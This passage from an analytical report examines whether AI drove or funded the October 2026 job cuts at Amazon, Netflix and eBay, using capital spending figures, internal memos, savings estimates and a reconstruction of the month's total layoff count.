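The day after the first round, Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* (2026) ended its headline with "As Company Plans $220 Billion AI Investment". This wording suggests a connection between the cuts and AI spending, but the approximately $220 billion Amazon plans to spend covers more than AI.

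Amazon's capital spending plan for 2026 covers all its businesses. AI data centres take the largest share, but the total also includes robots, chips and satellites. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 and announced a plan for $200 billion in February 2026. On 30 July Jassy raised the plan by 10%, to $220 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to ABC News' *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* (2026). Much of the increase therefore went on higher prices rather than extra capacity. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported from the October results call that most of the money goes to AWS, but Amazon has not published the exact share for AI.

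When Amazon cut the retail jobs, the plan was ten weeks old and three quarters of the year it covered had passed. There was no new commitment that month, so the cuts cannot have been a response to one.

Jassy says even this much spending falls short of customer demand. In July he told investors that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. In a podcast released on 23 October he said that AWS was leaving "a meaningful amount of demand on the table". EconoTimes' *Amazon's $220 Billion 2026 Spending Plan Still Leaves AWS Demand Unmet* (2026) reports that AWS had sold its 2026 supply apart from a reserve for on-demand use, and that customers had committed to most of the larger allocations for 2027 and booked a sizeable portion of 2028.

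AWS grew 39.3% in the third quarter, its fastest rate in nearly five years, which supports the chief executive's description of demand. But he also has a strong incentive to describe demand this way, because he has to justify record spending.

If he is right, the shortage is relevant to the job cuts in two ways. First, money saved in October 2026 could not have produced a new data centre for customers who were waiting then, because Amazon starts investing in one about two years before it can install the servers. The money might have bought servers for an existing data centre, since Amazon orders those only a few months ahead. Second, the shortage gives Amazon a reason to favour AWS over its other businesses. When customers have already reserved computing power that does not exist yet, a dollar spent on AWS is likely to earn more than a dollar spent on the books division.

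### What the savings would pay for

Amazon has not disclosed how much it saves by cutting a corporate job, so the comparison below of savings with the $220 billion again assumes $300,000 a year per job.

| Jobs cut | Saving per year | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (upper limit for 7 October) | $0.3 billion | 0.14% |
| 2,250 (upper limit for all three autumn rounds) | $0.7 billion | 0.3% |
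| 30,000 (October 2025 and January 2026) | $9 billion | 4% |

At $220 billion a year, Amazon spends $0.3 billion in about twelve hours. To fund the whole plan from payroll savings, it would have to cut more than 730,000 corporate jobs, about twice as many as it has. Even if each job cut saved $500,000, the first October round would save less than a quarter of one per cent of the plan.

The retail cuts did not meaningfully fund the data centres, and a headline that pairs the two numbers gives the wrong impression of their relative size. The $9 billion from the 30,000 earlier cuts, however, would have paid for almost half of the increase that Jassy announced in July.

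The savings can also be compared with Amazon's cash shortfall, which matters to a finance department because the company pays for most of its investment out of the cash its businesses generate. In the twelve months to 30 September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than a year earlier. Its purchases of property and equipment grew faster, rising by $94.8 billion, which Amazon put down mainly to AI, Newsroom America reported. Free cash flow, the cash left after those purchases, went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion. A saving of $9 billion a year equals about a fifth of that deficit, while the saving from the first October round equals less than 1%.

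Investors had begun to worry about the deficit. Amazon's shares had risen more than 9% in after-hours trading in July, when Jassy raised the spending plan. On 29 October they fell 7% after the results, as shareholders worried about the main retail business and the cash going into AI, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The fall came after both October rounds, so it cannot have caused them. It came before the December round, but Amazon may have already decided on that round, since a month is a short time to plan one. On the results call, Jassy insisted Amazon could afford its plans and said spending would rise significantly again in 2027, Wallstreetcn reported.

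Job cuts can also raise profit, which investors watch as closely as cash. The cost of a data centre is spread across the profit figures for the years in which Amazon uses it, while a lower wage bill shows up at once. Amazon (2026) reports a third-quarter operating profit of $28.1 billion, or 13.9% of sales, the highest margin in its history. Savings of $9 billion a year come to $2.25 billion a quarter, which is 8% of that profit and a little over one percentage point of the margin. The large rounds may thus have helped Amazon to report record profitability while spending on data centres reduced its cash. In that looser sense, the cuts would help to pay for AI by making the spending easier for shareholders to accept. The first October round would add only about four hundredths of a percentage point to the margin, too little for shareholders to notice.

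None of this shows what Amazon told its managers. The company could have asked each division to hold down its payroll so that AWS could grow. A division head who then cut a few hundred jobs would have been cutting to pay for AI, even if the savings were small. An internal budget instruction would show that this happened, but none has become public.

### The emails to former employees

Free Press Journal relayed a Business Insider report, based on recruitment emails, that Amazon's recruiters had been approaching former employees, including some the company had laid off, about jobs in AI, machine learning and cloud computing. In August, vice president Swami Sivasubramanian's AWS group, which builds AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), wrote to former staff as part of "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative". A recruiter for AWS's finance department offered one former employee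 a faster interview process.

Amazon did not dispute the emails. A spokeswoman, Haley Silva, said that rehiring former employees was an established practice across the company and that it considered candidates for any vacancy. She denied only that the recruiters were targeting people who had left over Amazon's return-to-office rule. Her reply makes the report credible. The emails show that Amazon invited people to apply, but nobody has published how many it hired.

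Recruiting for AI teams while cutting retail and device teams fits a shift of staff budgets towards AI products. It is weaker evidence of AI replacing workers, since Amazon was looking for people to build and sell AI. The recruiting emails went out in August, before any of the autumn rounds, so Amazon was not trying to win back people it had dismissed in October. Employees who lost their jobs in December can apply for other jobs at the company. If many of them moved to AWS, that would be firmer evidence of a shift than a recruiter's email, but Amazon has not released figures on internal moves.

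## 14 October 2026: Netflix cuts about 6% of its staff

Netflix announced its cut a week after Amazon's first October round and was more open than Amazon about the size. Its co-chief executives, Greg Peters and Ted Sarandos, told staff in a memo on 14 October that the company would cut about 6% of its workforce. According to AV Club's *Netflix axes 1,000 jobs* (2026), the Hollywood news site Puck had reported a week earlier that Netflix was planning a restructuring in response to stagnant viewing and a falling share price.

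### The memo

Peters and Sarandos began by announcing that Netflix was making "a number of organizational changes" and that the resulting job losses would be heaviest in product (the division that designs the app and its features), technology, legal and human resources. *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* (Lang, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

They gave their reasons in a single paragraph. They said Netflix has an ambitious mission, so it must be "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources". They also said the business is growing and on course to meet its forecast for the year. The company will keep investing aggressively in "high-impact areas", which they did not name, and they said this requires "focused choices across the business".

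Netflix did not mention AI in the announcement or in the paragraph giving its reasons. Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg all had the memo, and none reported a remark about AI in it. Reporters are unlikely to have left one out, because other companies were blaming AI for job cuts that year. Netflix declined to comment beyond the memo, according to ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026).

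The memo describes a change of priorities, with Netflix spending less on some work to spend more on other work. Unlike Dorsey at Block, Peters and Sarandos did not claim that fewer people could now do the same work. But "high-impact areas" is as vague as Amazon's "biggest bets" and could include AI.

On 30 September, Sarandos told a Bloomberg conference that live sports, podcasts and video games would help to keep customers interested, but that Netflix's success would depend on its films and series, according to The Straits Times' *Netflix cuts of film and TV executives hint at programming woes* (2026). TheWrap's *Netflix Product Team Hit With Layoffs* reported that the product division's plans for 2026 included live voting and TV games. Some of these projects may use AI, but "high-impact areas" most naturally refers to entertainment.

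### How many jobs

Netflix had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so a 6% cut would be about 960 jobs. Most reports rounded this to "nearly 1,000" or "roughly 1,000". The memo's "roughly 6%" could mean 5.5% to 6.5%, or 880 to 1,040 jobs. *Netflix holds quarterly earnings call following leadership shakeup and layoffs* (del Barco, 2026) gives the number as more than 1,000. At exactly 6%, that would require a workforce of about 16,700, which is possible if Netflix kept hiring in 2026.

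Netflix's last big cut came in 2022. It dismissed 150 people in May, when it had more than 11,000 employees (Wanna, 2022), and another 300 in June (Niasse and Shaw, 2022).

| | May and June 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | About 450 | About 960 |
| Share of staff | About 4% | About 6% |
| Business before the cut | First loss of subscribers in more than a decade | Revenue and profit rising, but revenue growth slowing |
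| Share price before the cut | Down more than 70% from its peak in November 2021 | Down about 25% since the start of the year |

The 2022 cuts show that Netflix cuts staff when growth disappoints, even without AI tools to take over the work. ChatGPT, which introduced most offices to generative AI, came out later, in November 2022. But in 2026 Netflix cut a larger share of its staff under milder pressure, so something besides slower growth probably contributed.

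One possible explanation for the cut is that Netflix is unusually ready to dismiss people. In 2001 it laid off a third of its employees and came to believe that a smaller, stronger staff worked better, an idea it calls "talent density" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *25 years ago, Netflix laid off a third of its employees*). Reed Hastings, the co-founder who ran the company until 2023, recalled thinking that perhaps it should repeat the layoffs every year, then deciding that this was impractical. Managers instead apply a "keeper test" and quickly dismiss anyone they would not fight to keep (Fortune, 2026). But managers use the test to judge individuals, while the October cut fell most heavily on particular departments. Bloomberg's reporters also found the size of the cut extraordinary, even for a company that routinely dismisses people.

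The evidence for over-hiring is weaker at Netflix than at Amazon. The usual sign of over-hiring is staff growing faster than revenue, but Netflix's workforce grew by up to 45% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, while its annual revenue rose by about 52%, from $29.7 billion to $45.2 billion. Netflix could still have ended up with more people than it wanted if it hired expecting faster growth.

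### Which teams

The memo gave no figures for individual departments. The product division had roughly 6,000 employees in February 2026, according to Mediaweek's *Netflix slashes product team roles amid leadership reshuffle* (2026). That is more than a third of the workforce, so at the company-wide rate of 6% it would have lost about 360 jobs. Its size alone could put it at the top of a list of the hardest-hit departments. Legal and human resources departments are usually much smaller, so their presence on the list suggests that they lost more than 6% of their staff.

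Netflix had already begun to reorganise product and technology. Its head of product, Eunice Kim, left in September 2025, and on 2 February 2026 the company promoted its technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, to run product, engineering and data together. Soon afterwards it dismissed several dozen people in the product division, less than 1% of the total, mostly middle managers and administrators.

When one executive takes over two divisions, some of their managers and planners end up doing the same work. The October cut may have been a second, larger stage of this reorganisation, much as Amazon's January 2026 cut completed the one from October 2025. A breakdown by job title would test this. The reorganisation would be a good explanation if managers lost their jobs more often than engineers, but AI would be a more plausible cause if the cut mainly affected programmers.

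Slower hiring would explain the cuts in human resources, as it would at Amazon. The legal cuts are harder to explain. AI tools can review contracts, but Netflix has not named any such tool as a reason for the cuts. Netflix dropped a very large takeover in February, which may have left its lawyers with less to do. However, the deal lasted less than three months, and outside law firms usually do much of the work on a takeover.

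Netflix also dismissed film and television staff, including Doug Belgrad, a former Sony Pictures executive, and Carolina Garcia, a director of original series who had worked on *Stranger Things*. The Straits Times reported other cuts in series development, publicity and the buying of independent films. Lang reported that two animation managers also lost their jobs, but found it unclear whether any production artists did. Choosing scripts and dealing with film-makers depend on taste and personal contacts, so Netflix probably did not dismiss these people to replace them with AI.

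*Netflix layoffs reveal Hollywood-tech culture clash* (Mullick, 2026) links the layoffs and leadership changes to tension between the company's Hollywood executives and its Silicon Valley technologists. This tension could have influenced which departments lost people, but both sides lost jobs, so the cut did not simply favor either.

### Slower growth and the lost Warner Bros. deal

Netflix was in good financial health when it made the cut. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 13% to $12.56 billion and its profit rose 9% to $3.4 billion. But revenue growth had slowed from 16% in 2025, and the company's forecast for the third quarter was below what analysts expected. According to AV Club, Sarandos admitted at the September conference that Netflix was not growing as fast as he wanted, but added that the business was "great and growing fine".

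Viewing was growing more slowly than revenue. Customers watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, only 2% more than a year earlier, according to the media analyst Craig Huber. Most of the revenue growth must therefore have come from something other than longer viewing, such as higher prices, new subscribers and advertising. Netflix can raise prices only so far if people do not watch more.

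Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, found that Americans spent 73 minutes a day on the Netflix app, up from a year earlier but down from each of the previous two quarters. This is weaker evidence than Huber's figure because it excludes viewing on television sets. Some recent series had also lost viewers in their second seasons, and Netflix won its fewest Emmy awards in a decade.

YouTube and TikTok compete with Netflix for viewers' time and have a cost advantage because their users make most of the videos. Ross Benes, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, argued that Netflix's subscription business was approaching the limit of its growth and that the company had struggled to find another large source of revenue (Jayaprakash and Mehraj, 2026, *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022*).

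Netflix could have grown by buying a rival. In December 2025 it agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO Max, for $82.7 billion. Peters and Sarandos assured staff that the two businesses did not overlap and that no studios would close, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix CEOs Seek to Reassure Staff About Warner Bros. Deal* (2025). Netflix withdrew in February 2026, after Paramount made a competing bid.

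Paramount completed its purchase of all of Warner Bros. Discovery in early October, about a week before Netflix's memo. Reuters put the price at $110 billion and the Associated Press at $81 billion. The higher figure very likely includes the debt Paramount took on. The merged company, Skydance, plans to combine HBO Max and Paramount+ into one service.

Netflix never completed its Warner Bros. deal, so it had no duplicate departments to remove. But the failed bid deepened investors' doubts about Netflix's strategy and left the company to find growth in its existing business while a rival became larger. That would give its executives a reason to review their spending, as the memo describes.

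### The results of 20 October

Netflix published its third-quarter results six days after the memo. Revenue rose 12% to $12.87 billion and profit rose 44% to $3.66 billion, according to Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*. The increase in profit was so large partly because a tax dispute in Brazil had cost Netflix about $619 million in the same quarter of 2025. Without that charge, profit would have risen by roughly 15%.

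Investors focused on the outlook. Netflix lowered its forecast for advertising sales and expected fourth-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, slightly less than analysts had predicted. Its shares fell 4.1% in after-hours trading, according to the Brandon Sun's *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026), which carried the same agency report. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said investors were worried about soft viewing, slower revenue growth, a weaker outlook for profit margins and the departure of content executives.

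In the same week as the job cuts, Netflix announced that it was replacing Bela Bajaria, its chief content officer. Peter Rice took over on 26 October. Stout (2026), in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, reported that on the results call Netflix linked the changes at the top of its content business to slowing viewing in the United States. This is the clearest reason the company has given for any of its October changes, but it applies to the people who choose films and series. It does not explain why most of the job losses were in product, technology, legal and human resources.

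Lang suggested that Netflix had timed the layoffs to please investors before the results. If so, it gained little, since the shares rose 0.7% on the day of the announcement and fell by far more after the results.

### How Netflix uses AI

Netflix has used machine learning for many years to recommend films and series, but its use of generative AI is more recent. In July 2025 Sarandos told investors that *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series, contained the first finished footage made with generative AI in a Netflix original. The footage showed a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, and he said the team had completed it ten times faster than conventional visual-effects tools would have allowed. Netflix had announced in May 2025 that it would use generative AI to make ads that combine advertisers' products with imagery from its shows.

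Neither use of AI is closely related to the work of the departments that lost the most jobs. Faster visual effects could reduce the work for effects artists, but not for lawyers or recruiters. Producing advertisements automatically might save designers time, but it also requires engineers to build the system.

Software development is a more likely link to AI, because product and technology staff write and maintain code, which AI tools do especially well. Netflix's engineers very probably use such tools, but unlike Block, Netflix gave no figure for its engineers' output when it announced its cut. Without one, there is no way to tell whether AI had reduced the number of engineers it needed.

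The product and technology departments that lost jobs also build Netflix's own AI, including its recommendation software. Cutting jobs there would be an odd way to start moving salary spending towards AI products, unless Netflix planned to replace some of those employees with AI specialists. Its job advertisements over the following months would show whether it was recruiting them.

### Weighing the explanations

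AI may have played a part in the cut, because the affected departments do work that it can partly do, such as programming, reviewing contracts and screening job applicants. By October 2026 the tools were far better than they had been even a year before. Netflix also made the cut while its revenue was growing and promised to meet its forecast anyway, so its executives evidently believed that fewer people could keep the business running. They may also have cut jobs because they expected productivity gains, as many executives told Davenport and Srinivasan they had done.

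This makes it plausible that AI contributed to the cuts, particularly in product and technology. But merging two divisions and slowing hiring would also shrink the same departments, and the merger is documented. Netflix could equally expect to manage with fewer people because it is removing layers of management or dropping projects. Netflix has announced nothing that shows a particular AI system doing the work of the people who left.

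The claim that Netflix cut jobs to pay for AI is also hard to support. Netflix finished moving its streaming service's computing to Amazon's AWS in 2016 and rents computing power there, so it has no data-centre budget like Amazon's. At the $300,000 per job assumed for Amazon, cutting 960 jobs would save $288 million a year. That could pay for a substantial AI programme at a company of Netflix's size, so the amount alone does not rule out the motive, but it could equally pay for sports rights or several expensive series.

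The savings may matter more for the profit margin. They would come to $72 million a quarter, or a little over 0.5% of third-quarter revenue. Investors would notice a half-point change in the margin, and margins were among the worries Belton listed. Pressure from investors is therefore a more convincing motive at Netflix than it was for Amazon's small autumn rounds of cuts.

Slower growth and changed priorities explain the timing better than AI does. Sarandos complained about growth two weeks before the memo, Puck linked the coming restructuring to viewing and the share price, and Netflix replaced its content chief in the same week. Several American news outlets read the cut this way. CBS News headlined its report *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows*, and the Reuters and Associated Press reports did not mention AI.

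Merging product and technology explains much of Netflix's choice of departments, and slower hiring explains the cuts in human resources. Together they explain most of the job cuts, but not those in legal. Slower growth does not explain the choice, because lawyers and programmers do not determine how well a show's second season does.

Netflix's explanation for the cuts gets the grade "AI not mentioned". As with Amazon, general remarks about AI on the results call would not change the grade. Netflix has not denied that AI played a part, so the grade does not rule out some use of AI in the departments it cut.

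## 20 and 21 October 2026: eBay announces a 9% cut

On the evening of 20 October, the day Netflix published its results, eBay chief executive Jamie Iannone told staff in a memo that the company would cut about 9% of its workforce. Reuters obtained the memo, and an eBay spokesperson confirmed the cut on 21 October. eBay runs an online marketplace for new and used goods and earns most of its money from sellers' fees and advertising. It had already cut about 800 jobs in February.

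### The memo and the statement

Iannone wrote that "our strategy is working" and that further growth would require "thoughtful choices about where we focus and invest". Liz Morton, who edits Value Added Resource, a news site for online sellers, reported in *eBay Cuts 9% Of Workforce In Second Major Round Of Layoffs* (2026) that he wanted to simplify operations, sharpen priorities and move resources to areas with more room to grow. A spokesperson told her that eBay wanted to keep operating "from a position of strength" by matching its teams and resources to its main priorities.

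Neither Iannone nor the spokesperson mentions AI in their quoted statements. Only parts of the memo are public, but the articles that draw on Reuters' copy do not give AI as a reason either.

eBay did not name the teams or places that would lose jobs, and it did not say whether it would move or refill any of the positions. Iannone wrote that the people affected would hear within days. On TheLayoff.com, a forum where employees post anonymously, some said that meetings with managers had appeared in their calendars for the next day.

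In a securities filing of 22 October, eBay estimated that the cut would cost $130 million to $150 million, mostly for severance pay and benefits, as Morton reported in *eBay Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). That is $130,000 to $150,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 jobs. Amazon's severance charge in October 2025 was about $129,000 for each corporate job cut. eBay's cut therefore probably fell mostly on well-paid office staff, such as engineers and managers, and less on customer-service agents in low-wage countries. The average could cover a mix of high-paid and low-paid jobs, though, and WARN notices would be better evidence for the American jobs.

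### 1,000 jobs or 1,100

News reports put the number of jobs to be cut at about 1,000 or about 1,100. *eBay to cut about 1,000 jobs in second round of layoffs* (Betz, 2026) gave the lower figure, and *eBay сократит 9% рабочей силы* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian report based on Reuters, gave the higher one. *eBay 全球裁员 9%，约 1100 人受影响* (杨, 2026) gave the higher figure in its headline and the lower one, from the news agency AFP, in its text.

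The two totals are 9% of different workforces. The higher one is based on the 12,300 people eBay employed at the end of 2025, as 信報財經新聞's *eBay精簡並加碼增長領域 擬裁員約9%* (2026) explains, and 9% of 12,300 is 1,107. The lower one is based on the roughly 11,500 jobs left after eBay cut about 800 in February, and 9% of 11,500 is 1,035.

The lower total is better because it is also eBay's own figure. A spokesperson confirmed that the company would cut around 1,000 jobs, according to Tech Times UK's *eBay Axes 1,000 Jobs in 9% Staff Cull Despite Surging Stock* (2026). The 11,500 figure is only an estimate, because eBay also hired people, lost others and acquired a smaller company during the year. Including the February cut, eBay announced about 1,800 job cuts in eight months, equal to 15% of its workforce at the end of 2025.

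### What eBay said in February

eBay announced the earlier cut on 26 February. It said it was acting to "reinvest across our business and align our structure with our strategic priorities", and that it would continue to hire in key areas, according to Bloomberg's *EBay Is Laying Off About 800 Workers, 6% of Global Workforce* (2026). HCAMag's *eBay cuts 800 jobs, extending tech’s long restructuring cycle* took the promise of hiring as a sign that eBay was reallocating its workforce and not simply shrinking it.

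The statement does not mention AI, but some accounts of the February cut give AI as a reason. Particle.news' *eBay Cuts 800 Jobs, About 6% of Staff, to Refocus Strategy* reports that management would redirect the savings to AI and to favoured product categories such as collectibles and car parts. AllMind's *eBay announces workforce reduction amid business restructuring* makes the same claim. Both are machine-written news summaries, and neither quotes a manager to support the claim.

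AllMind also says that management blamed the cut on headcount growing faster than the business. eBay gave that explanation for an earlier cut, in January 2024, when it eliminated 1,000 jobs and said that "our overall headcount and expenses have outpaced the growth of our business" (Fortune, 2024). AllMind seems to have merged the two announcements, which makes its claim about AI less trustworthy too.

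Eurofound, a European Union agency that records large restructurings, is a more serious source. Its *eBay, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) attributes the cuts to a realignment towards priorities such as AI and the purchase of Depop, a second-hand fashion app. That wording is Eurofound's own, and eBay's public statement mentioned only "strategic priorities".

The link to AI may have started as background in news reports. CNBC's *EBay laying off about 800 roles, or 6% of its workforce* quoted eBay's statement, and the reporter added that the company had been investing heavily in AI. Abdullahi (2026), in *eBay Lays Off 6% of Workforce Amid $1.2B Depop Deal*, also mentioned the AI investment alongside the cuts. A summary of such an article can easily present the reporter's remark as management's reason. An internal message that named AI would settle whether management gave it as a reason,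 but none of these accounts quotes one.

eMarketer's *eBay layoffs signal tighter cost control amid strategic shifts* suggested something different, that eBay's tight control of costs could reflect a growing reliance on AI. That would be closer to replacement than to paying for AI. But the research firm offered it as a possibility, after first pointing to the expense of integrating Depop.

eBay had also made cuts of similar size before AI tools could do much office work:

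| Announced | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason eBay gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | About 500 | 4% | Weaker consumer spending after the pandemic boom in online shopping |
| January 2024 | About 1,000 | 9% | Headcount and expenses had outgrown the business |
| February 2026 | About 800 | 6% | Reinvestment, and a structure that fits its priorities |
| October 2026 | About 1,000 | 9% | Simpler operations, and more resources for areas with growth potential |

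The reasons eBay gave became vaguer over time. In 2023 and 2024 it cited weak demand or too many employees. In 2026, when sales were growing quickly, it mentioned only priorities. eBay may have had new reasons, or it may still have thought it had too many employees and preferred not to say so again.

### Staff reports of work moving abroad

Employees attributed the February cut to eBay moving their jobs overseas. In *eBay Layoffs Impact ~800 Employees as Company Moves More Positions Overseas*, Morton collected reports of dismissals from staff in Oregon, Utah, Texas and California. She later wrote that the California cuts fell heavily on engineering, development, payments and finance. WARN notices listed 243 jobs at the San Jose headquarters and 28 in San Francisco, according to Particle.news. Together, those are about a third of the 800 jobs cut.

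The website StrongYes relayed anonymous posts claiming that American jobs were going to India and Ireland. In one, an employee said half of a team had lost their jobs as the positions moved. eBay has not verified these claims. But it had earlier announced plans to expand in cheaper countries, including India, and to reduce jobs elsewhere, so the claim about India is plausible.

The claim about Ireland is weaker. Eurofound reported that eBay planned to cut about 50 of its roughly 1,000 Irish jobs in the same round. That is 5%, slightly less than the 6% it cut worldwide. Ireland therefore does not look like the main destination for moved jobs, although eBay could have closed some posts there while opening others.

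If eBay did move engineering jobs to India, AI did not replace those employees, and the same job titles should appear in its Indian job listings within a few months. For the October cut, there are not even staff reports of this kind.

Tech Times UK also reproduced a post by LayoffHedge, an X account that tracks job cuts. LayoffHedge said that over the period of the two cuts, eBay had filed 664 petitions for H-1B visas, which allow American employers to hire skilled foreigners. The number is little evidence of jobs moving abroad, because H-1B employees work in the United States and companies also file petitions to renew the visas of people they already employ.

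### GameStop's bid

In May 2026, between the two cuts, the video-game retailer GameStop made an unsolicited offer to buy eBay for about $56 billion. eBay's board rejected the offer as neither credible nor attractive. GameStop then increased its stake in eBay to about 9.8%.

GameStop's chief executive, Ryan Cohen, wanted eBay to cut its annual expenses by $2 billion, with large reductions in sales and marketing, product development and administration. He especially criticized the size of its workforce. "I think that a business like eBay can be run from my house," he told an interviewer in May, adding that it did not need 11,500 employees.

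Five months later, eBay announced it would cut about 1,000 jobs. A board that turns down a takeover has to persuade shareholders that the company will do better on its own, and lower costs help make that case. Cohen also remained a large shareholder and could continue his public criticism.

The timing does not prove that Cohen influenced the cut. Morton noted that eBay has not indicated whether Cohen's proposals played any part. eBay was evidently willing to cut jobs without his urging. It cut 800 in February, before his bid, and explained that cut in much the same terms. In January 2024 it made a cut as large as October's.

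He also wanted eBay to spend much less on sales and marketing, but in the third quarter it spent 23% more than a year earlier. The job cuts would also save much less than the $2 billion in his plan. At the $300,000 a year assumed for an office job at Amazon and Netflix, cutting 1,000 jobs would save $300 million, or 15% of that amount. Both 2026 cuts together would save $540 million, or 27%.

eBay's shares had risen nearly 40% in 2026 by the time of the announcement, against about 12% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so investors in general were not pressing it over a weak share price. Hopes of a higher bid may account for some of that rise. If Cohen did have an effect, it was probably on the size or timing of a cut that eBay was already inclined to make. Showing this would take evidence such as board papers or testimony, not just a sequence of dates.

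### Depop and the third-quarter results

eBay agreed in February to buy Depop from Etsy, another online marketplace, for about $1.2 billion. It completed the purchase on 30 July, and the price after preliminary adjustments was $1.4 billion. Depop appeals to younger shoppers, and nearly 90% of its users are under 34, according to People Matters, a human-resources news site.

Duplicate jobs from the Depop takeover cannot explain the February cut, because eBay did not own the app yet. By October it had owned Depop for almost three months, and some jobs may have overlapped. But eBay paid $1.4 billion for Depop, a fortieth of what GameStop offered for eBay, so the takeover is unlikely to have created close to 1,000 duplicate jobs.

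Depop's need for money explains the cuts better. Morton reported that on the results call of 28 October, eBay's finance chief, Peggy Alford, directly linked the job cuts to freeing resources for the company's highest growth priorities. Alford also said that more efficient marketing on the main eBay site had allowed the company to redirect spending to Depop.

Much of the extra money went to sales and marketing, according to the accounts. eBay spent $747 million on them in the third quarter, about $140 million more than a year earlier, as it invested in Depop and other priorities. Cutting 1,000 jobs at $300,000 each would save $75 million a quarter, just over half of that increase.

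eBay's sales were growing, so weak sales do not explain the cut. Revenue rose 15% to $3.1 billion in the second quarter, the last one eBay had reported before the memo. In the third quarter, revenue rose 14% to $3.2 billion and the value of goods sold rose 15% to $23.2 billion. Both beat the company's forecasts.

Excluding acquisitions and adjusted for exchange rates, revenue growth slowed from 14% in the second quarter to 11% in the third. The number of active buyers was unchanged from the previous quarter, at 136 million. Net income fell 16% to $501 million, and the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 20.3% to 19.2% in a year. eBay published these figures eight days after the memo, but the quarter had ended on 30 September, so Iannone and Alford very probably knew roughly what the results were when they approved the cut.

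A falling margin gives a company a reason to cut jobs even while it grows. The assumed savings of $75 million a quarter are about 2.3% of eBay's third-quarter revenue, more than twice the fall in its margin. eBay could use the savings to spend more on Depop without reporting lower profitability.

eBay was not short of cash. In the third quarter it spent $689 million on share buybacks and $138 million on dividends, more in total than the $749 million of free cash flow it generated. It planned to spend about $2 billion on buybacks over the full year, more than six times the assumed annual savings from the October cut. If it had needed money for AI or anything else, it could have bought back fewer shares. But that would not have improved its operating margin, because buybacks, unlike salaries, are not counted as an expense when calculating profit.

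### What eBay uses AI for

Alford's "highest growth priorities" could include AI. In September she and Iannone presented four sources of growth to investors at a Goldman Sachs conference: sales between private individuals, AI, livestreamed shopping and vehicles. Iannone called AI a "real structural tailwind", as Morton reported in *eBay Touts “New” Growth At Goldman Sachs* (2026).

eBay's main tool for sellers, Magical Listing, uses AI to draft item descriptions. Iannone said that the latest version had led to 50% more listings per seller in the United States, and that new sellers who used it were worth more to eBay over time. These are the company's own figures, and sellers who adopt a new tool may be more active than others anyway. eBay also lets shoppers search with ordinary sentences instead of keywords. It has since expanded its AI tools for listing many items at once, according to *eBay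 Winter 2026 Seller Check-In* (Morton, 2026).

These tools mostly save work for sellers, who used to write their own descriptions, and shoppers, who did their own searching, rather than for eBay's employees. A better listing tool can bring in more goods and more fees, but it does not do the job of an eBay accountant or payments engineer. It might reduce the number of sellers who contact customer service, but it might also add work for the staff who look for fraudulent or banned items, because there are more listings to check.

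Coding tools for eBay's own engineers would be a more direct link, since engineers were prominent among those laid off in February. But eBay, like Netflix, gave no figure for its engineers' output when it announced either cut, so the engineering cuts could also reflect moving jobs to India or a smaller budget for older parts of the site.

### Grading February and October

On the scale used for Amazon and Netflix, the February cut is graded "AI not mentioned", based on the statement that Bloomberg and CNBC quoted. Particle.news and AllMind claim that the savings were meant for AI. If a memo or a manager's remark confirmed this, the grade would rise to "AI named as a cause".

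The October cut gets the same grade, on somewhat better evidence, because Iannone, the spokesperson and Alford all explained it in terms of priorities or growth. As with the other two companies, general remarks to investors, such as Iannone's praise for AI in September, do not change the grade. eBay has not denied that AI played a part in either cut.

eBay most likely cut jobs in October to move money from salaries to businesses it expected to grow faster. Alford said so, and the rise in marketing costs supports her account. Some of the money clearly went to Depop. Some may also have gone to AI, but eBay has not published a breakdown.

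There is less evidence that eBay moved jobs along with the money. If it had replaced most of the people it dismissed in February with new staff in "key areas", its workforce would have returned to about 12,300, and a 9% cut would have meant about 1,100 jobs. eBay instead gave a figure of around 1,000, which suggests a workforce nearer 11,100, even with Depop's employees included. This is only a rough estimate because both the percentage and the total are rounded. The headcount in eBay's next annual report, and the split between its spending on marketing and on product development, will show more clearly whether it hired people for other work or spent the savings elsewhere.

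## How the October total passed 5,000

The highest press estimates for Amazon, Netflix and eBay add up to about 3,350 job cuts in October. The total of more than 5,000 comes from NDTV Profit's end-of-month roundup, which combines company disclosures, press estimates and tracker entries. EconoTimes warned that this is not an official count of completed cuts.

### Rebuilding the sum

Besides the cuts at those three companies, EconoTimes describes October cuts at HubSpot and TomTom, and NDTV Profit very likely counted both. HubSpot planned to cut nearly 660 jobs at a cost of $65 million to $75 million, and its chief executive denied that efficiency gains from AI drove the decision. TomTom's reorganisation around three divisions affected about 200 roles.

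| October cut | As reported | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, online shop | Fewer than 1,000 | 580 |
| Amazon, devices | No more than 250 | 250 |
| Netflix | Roughly 1,000 | 880 |
| eBay | About 1,100 | 1,000 |
| HubSpot | Nearly 660 | 660 |
| TomTom | About 200 | 200 |
| Total | About 4,200 | About 3,600 |

The lower estimate for Amazon's retail business assumes that Washington State accounted for the same share of the job cuts as in earlier rounds. The lower estimate for Netflix uses 5.5% for "roughly 6%", and the one for eBay is the company's own figure.

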